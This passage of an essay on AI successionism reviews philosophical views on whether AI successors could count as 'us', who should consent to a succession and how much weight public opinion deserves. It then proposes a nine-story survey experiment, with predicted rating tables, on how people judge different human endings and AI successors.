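In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build AI while believing that it could be catastrophic are under psychological strain, and he thinks they are drawn to stories, such as successionism, in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. This explanation is a reason to be wary of enthusiasm within the industry, but it doesn't show that the enthusiasts are wrong. It also suggests that their views may not spread outside it, since most people don't build AI and have less to justify to themselves.

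Kulveit also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that replacement would mainly come about through force or trickery. A survey could check what people want. The objection about force or trickery does not apply to a succession that people freely choose, though it is fair to ask how likely such a succession is.

### Whether successors could be "us"

If people thought of some AIs as part of humanity, they might not regard the end of *Homo sapiens* as an extinction at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli relates this to two theories of what we are. According to animalism, we are human organisms, which makes it hard to count an AI as one of us. According to the psychological approach, we are minds or selves. Many people seem to feel that they would go wherever their brain went in a transplant, which supports this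 approach and makes it easier to imagine that an artificial mind could be one of us.

Sauchelli imagines descendants who have evolved into a new species after environmental damage. They speak some of our languages, appreciate our culture and have minds much like ours, so it seems odd to say that we have gone extinct. He thinks it is challenging to define "us" broadly enough to include such descendants but narrowly enough to exclude a dangerous AI.

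Laypeople may draw the line by ancestry instead. They could accept the evolved descendants because they came from human parents, and reject an AI with an equally human mind. The 2021 majority in favour of banning robot-human hybrids suggests that human ancestry may not be enough. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of existing people. A survey only about separate machines would miss this kind of replacement, which the public might judge more kindly or just as harshly.

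### Consent, responsibility and who decides

Whether consent would change people's judgments much is an open question. Consent is hard to establish when the decision takes generations. The people who begin a decline can't agree to it on behalf of grandchildren who may want large families, and people who grow up among persuasive AIs may choose under the AIs' influence.

Planning could make replacement by AI either less or more acceptable to the public. People tend to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, so they might blame a society that planned its replacement and forgive one that drifted into it. But a planned replacement could include votes and safeguards, which drift would not, and people might consider it more legitimate for that reason.

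It is also unclear who should decide. Lavazza and Vilaça expect disagreement about which human characteristics the successors should have, and an emergency may leave no time for a democratic procedure that everyone accepts. They suggest leaving the selection to an algorithm, which could consider all the relevant data without bias. However, someone would have to choose the data and the algorithm's goal, and people would disagree about those choices too. The slow threats in their proposal also seem to leave time for consultation.

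The people closest to the technology may want something quite different from the public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI while humanity survives, and contrasts this with the idea's unpopularity among the public. The estimate is informal, and it concerns handing over control rather than extinction. Still, a decision made inside AI companies could easily differ from one made by voters.

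### Whether lay judgments should count

Public opinion might be evidence about what is right. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in the 18th century that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of judging correctly, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a misleading question lowers everyone's chance to 48%, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time. A large sample therefore doesn't correct for wording that biases everyone toward the wrong answer.

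Wording strongly affects judgments about extinction, but that doesn't make them worthless. The reminder of the long term and the description of utopia both gave people something relevant to consider, so it makes sense that their judgments changed. Changes caused by the order of two questions, as in Spears's study of reasons to have a child, give more reason to doubt people's judgments, since the order has no bearing on ethics.

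Polls can also show the same direction of opinion even when their percentages vary. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of adults who think AI is moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, a majority in every poll, although the questions all differed. A judgment about succession that held across as many differently worded questions would be better evidence of public opinion than a larger majority on a single question.

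Philosophers have thought about these questions longer than most survey participants and notice implications that others miss. But they disagree with one another, and their conclusions, like laypeople's, often rest on intuitions about imaginary cases. I would therefore give lay judgments some weight as evidence, mainly when people still hold them after hearing the arguments on both sides.

People deserve a say in whether their own species continues, even if they are wrong about ethics. Teslo likewise argues that it would be unfair to impose something so momentous on people who had no say in it. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a poll in which half of voters said AI is moving too fast.

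Even so, a majority vote for succession could not provide consent for the minority who want humanity to continue, and a government would not be entitled to make couples have children because most voters opposed succession. Because extinction is irreversible, it seems reasonable to require much broader and more stable support for permitting it than for postponing it. The exception is Lavazza and Vilaça's emergency, in which waiting could mean that nothing survives.

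### An experiment on endings and successors

Researchers could test both predictions by expanding the four-story experiment to nine stories, combining each of three ways for humanity to end with each of three things that might follow. Each participant would read one story. The numbers show how someone with an *F* of 40 would judge each story if the direct harm were 100 for killing everyone, 50 for infertility and 0 for free choice. In these calculations, *s* is 0.25 for AIs without feelings and 0.75 for conscious AIs.

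| How humanity ends | Nothing follows | AIs without feelings | Conscious AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus painlessly kills everyone | 140 | 130 | 110 |
| A virus makes everyone infertile | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Everyone chooses not to have children | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Both kinds of AI should continue human science and culture equally well, so that only their feelings differ. The AIs should play no part in the virus or in people's choice, because otherwise participants would be judging a takeover. The infertility stories should rule out a cure, and all nine stories should state that no human will ever live again. In the stories without killing, the last generation should be comfortable in old age.

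Participants would rate how bad the outcome is and how wrong it would be for governments to let it happen, then say whether they would permit it themselves. For the last two questions, each scenario needs to give governments a harmless way to prevent the ending. They could distribute a vaccine against the virus, or offer parents enough support that some people would change their minds about having children. Otherwise, participants might permit chosen childlessness only because they imagine the police enforcing births.

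A seven-point scale may be too coarse for such terrible outcomes, so researchers could also ask people what death toll would be equally bad if recovery were guaranteed. Someone who gave the last story a badness of 10 would answer 10%. This measure would not work for the killing stories, because this person considers them worse than any pandemic with survivors.

The bottom row matters most for predicting whether people would accept a peaceful succession. These are some of the patterns it could show:

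| Nothing follows | AIs without feelings | Conscious AIs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | Successors make up for much of the loss, especially if they have feelings |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | People care that the culture continues, whoever continues it |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | AIs don't count as humanity's future |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | People would rather leave nothing than leave the world to AIs |
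| 5 | 5 | 5 | People hardly mind an extinction that everyone chooses |

Either of the first two rows would support the case that the public would accept AI succession, if most participants also said they would permit it. The third and fourth rows would support the case against acceptance, particularly if participants said it was wrong for governments to stand by. The last row would also predict acceptance, but for reasons unrelated to AI.

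The three ratings could differ from one another. People might permit a succession they thought was bad because they respected others' choices, or refuse to permit one whose outcome they thought was fine because they distrusted whoever was in charge or doubted that the AIs were really conscious. Averages could also hide disagreement. An average badness of 10 might mean that everyone has mild regrets, or that a quarter of people rate it at 40 and the rest see no loss.

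A tenth group could read the earlier coexistence story, in which humans survive alongside AI. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or 3,900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who would permit an outcome. A poll of 2,000 people would put 200 in each group, enough to detect a gap of about 14 points.

After participants give their first answers, researchers could show them the best arguments on both sides, including Faggella's torch and Erler's sleepwalker, and ask them again a week later. Researchers should randomize the order of the arguments. If the order changed which side had a majority, the results would be a poor guide to what the public would accept.
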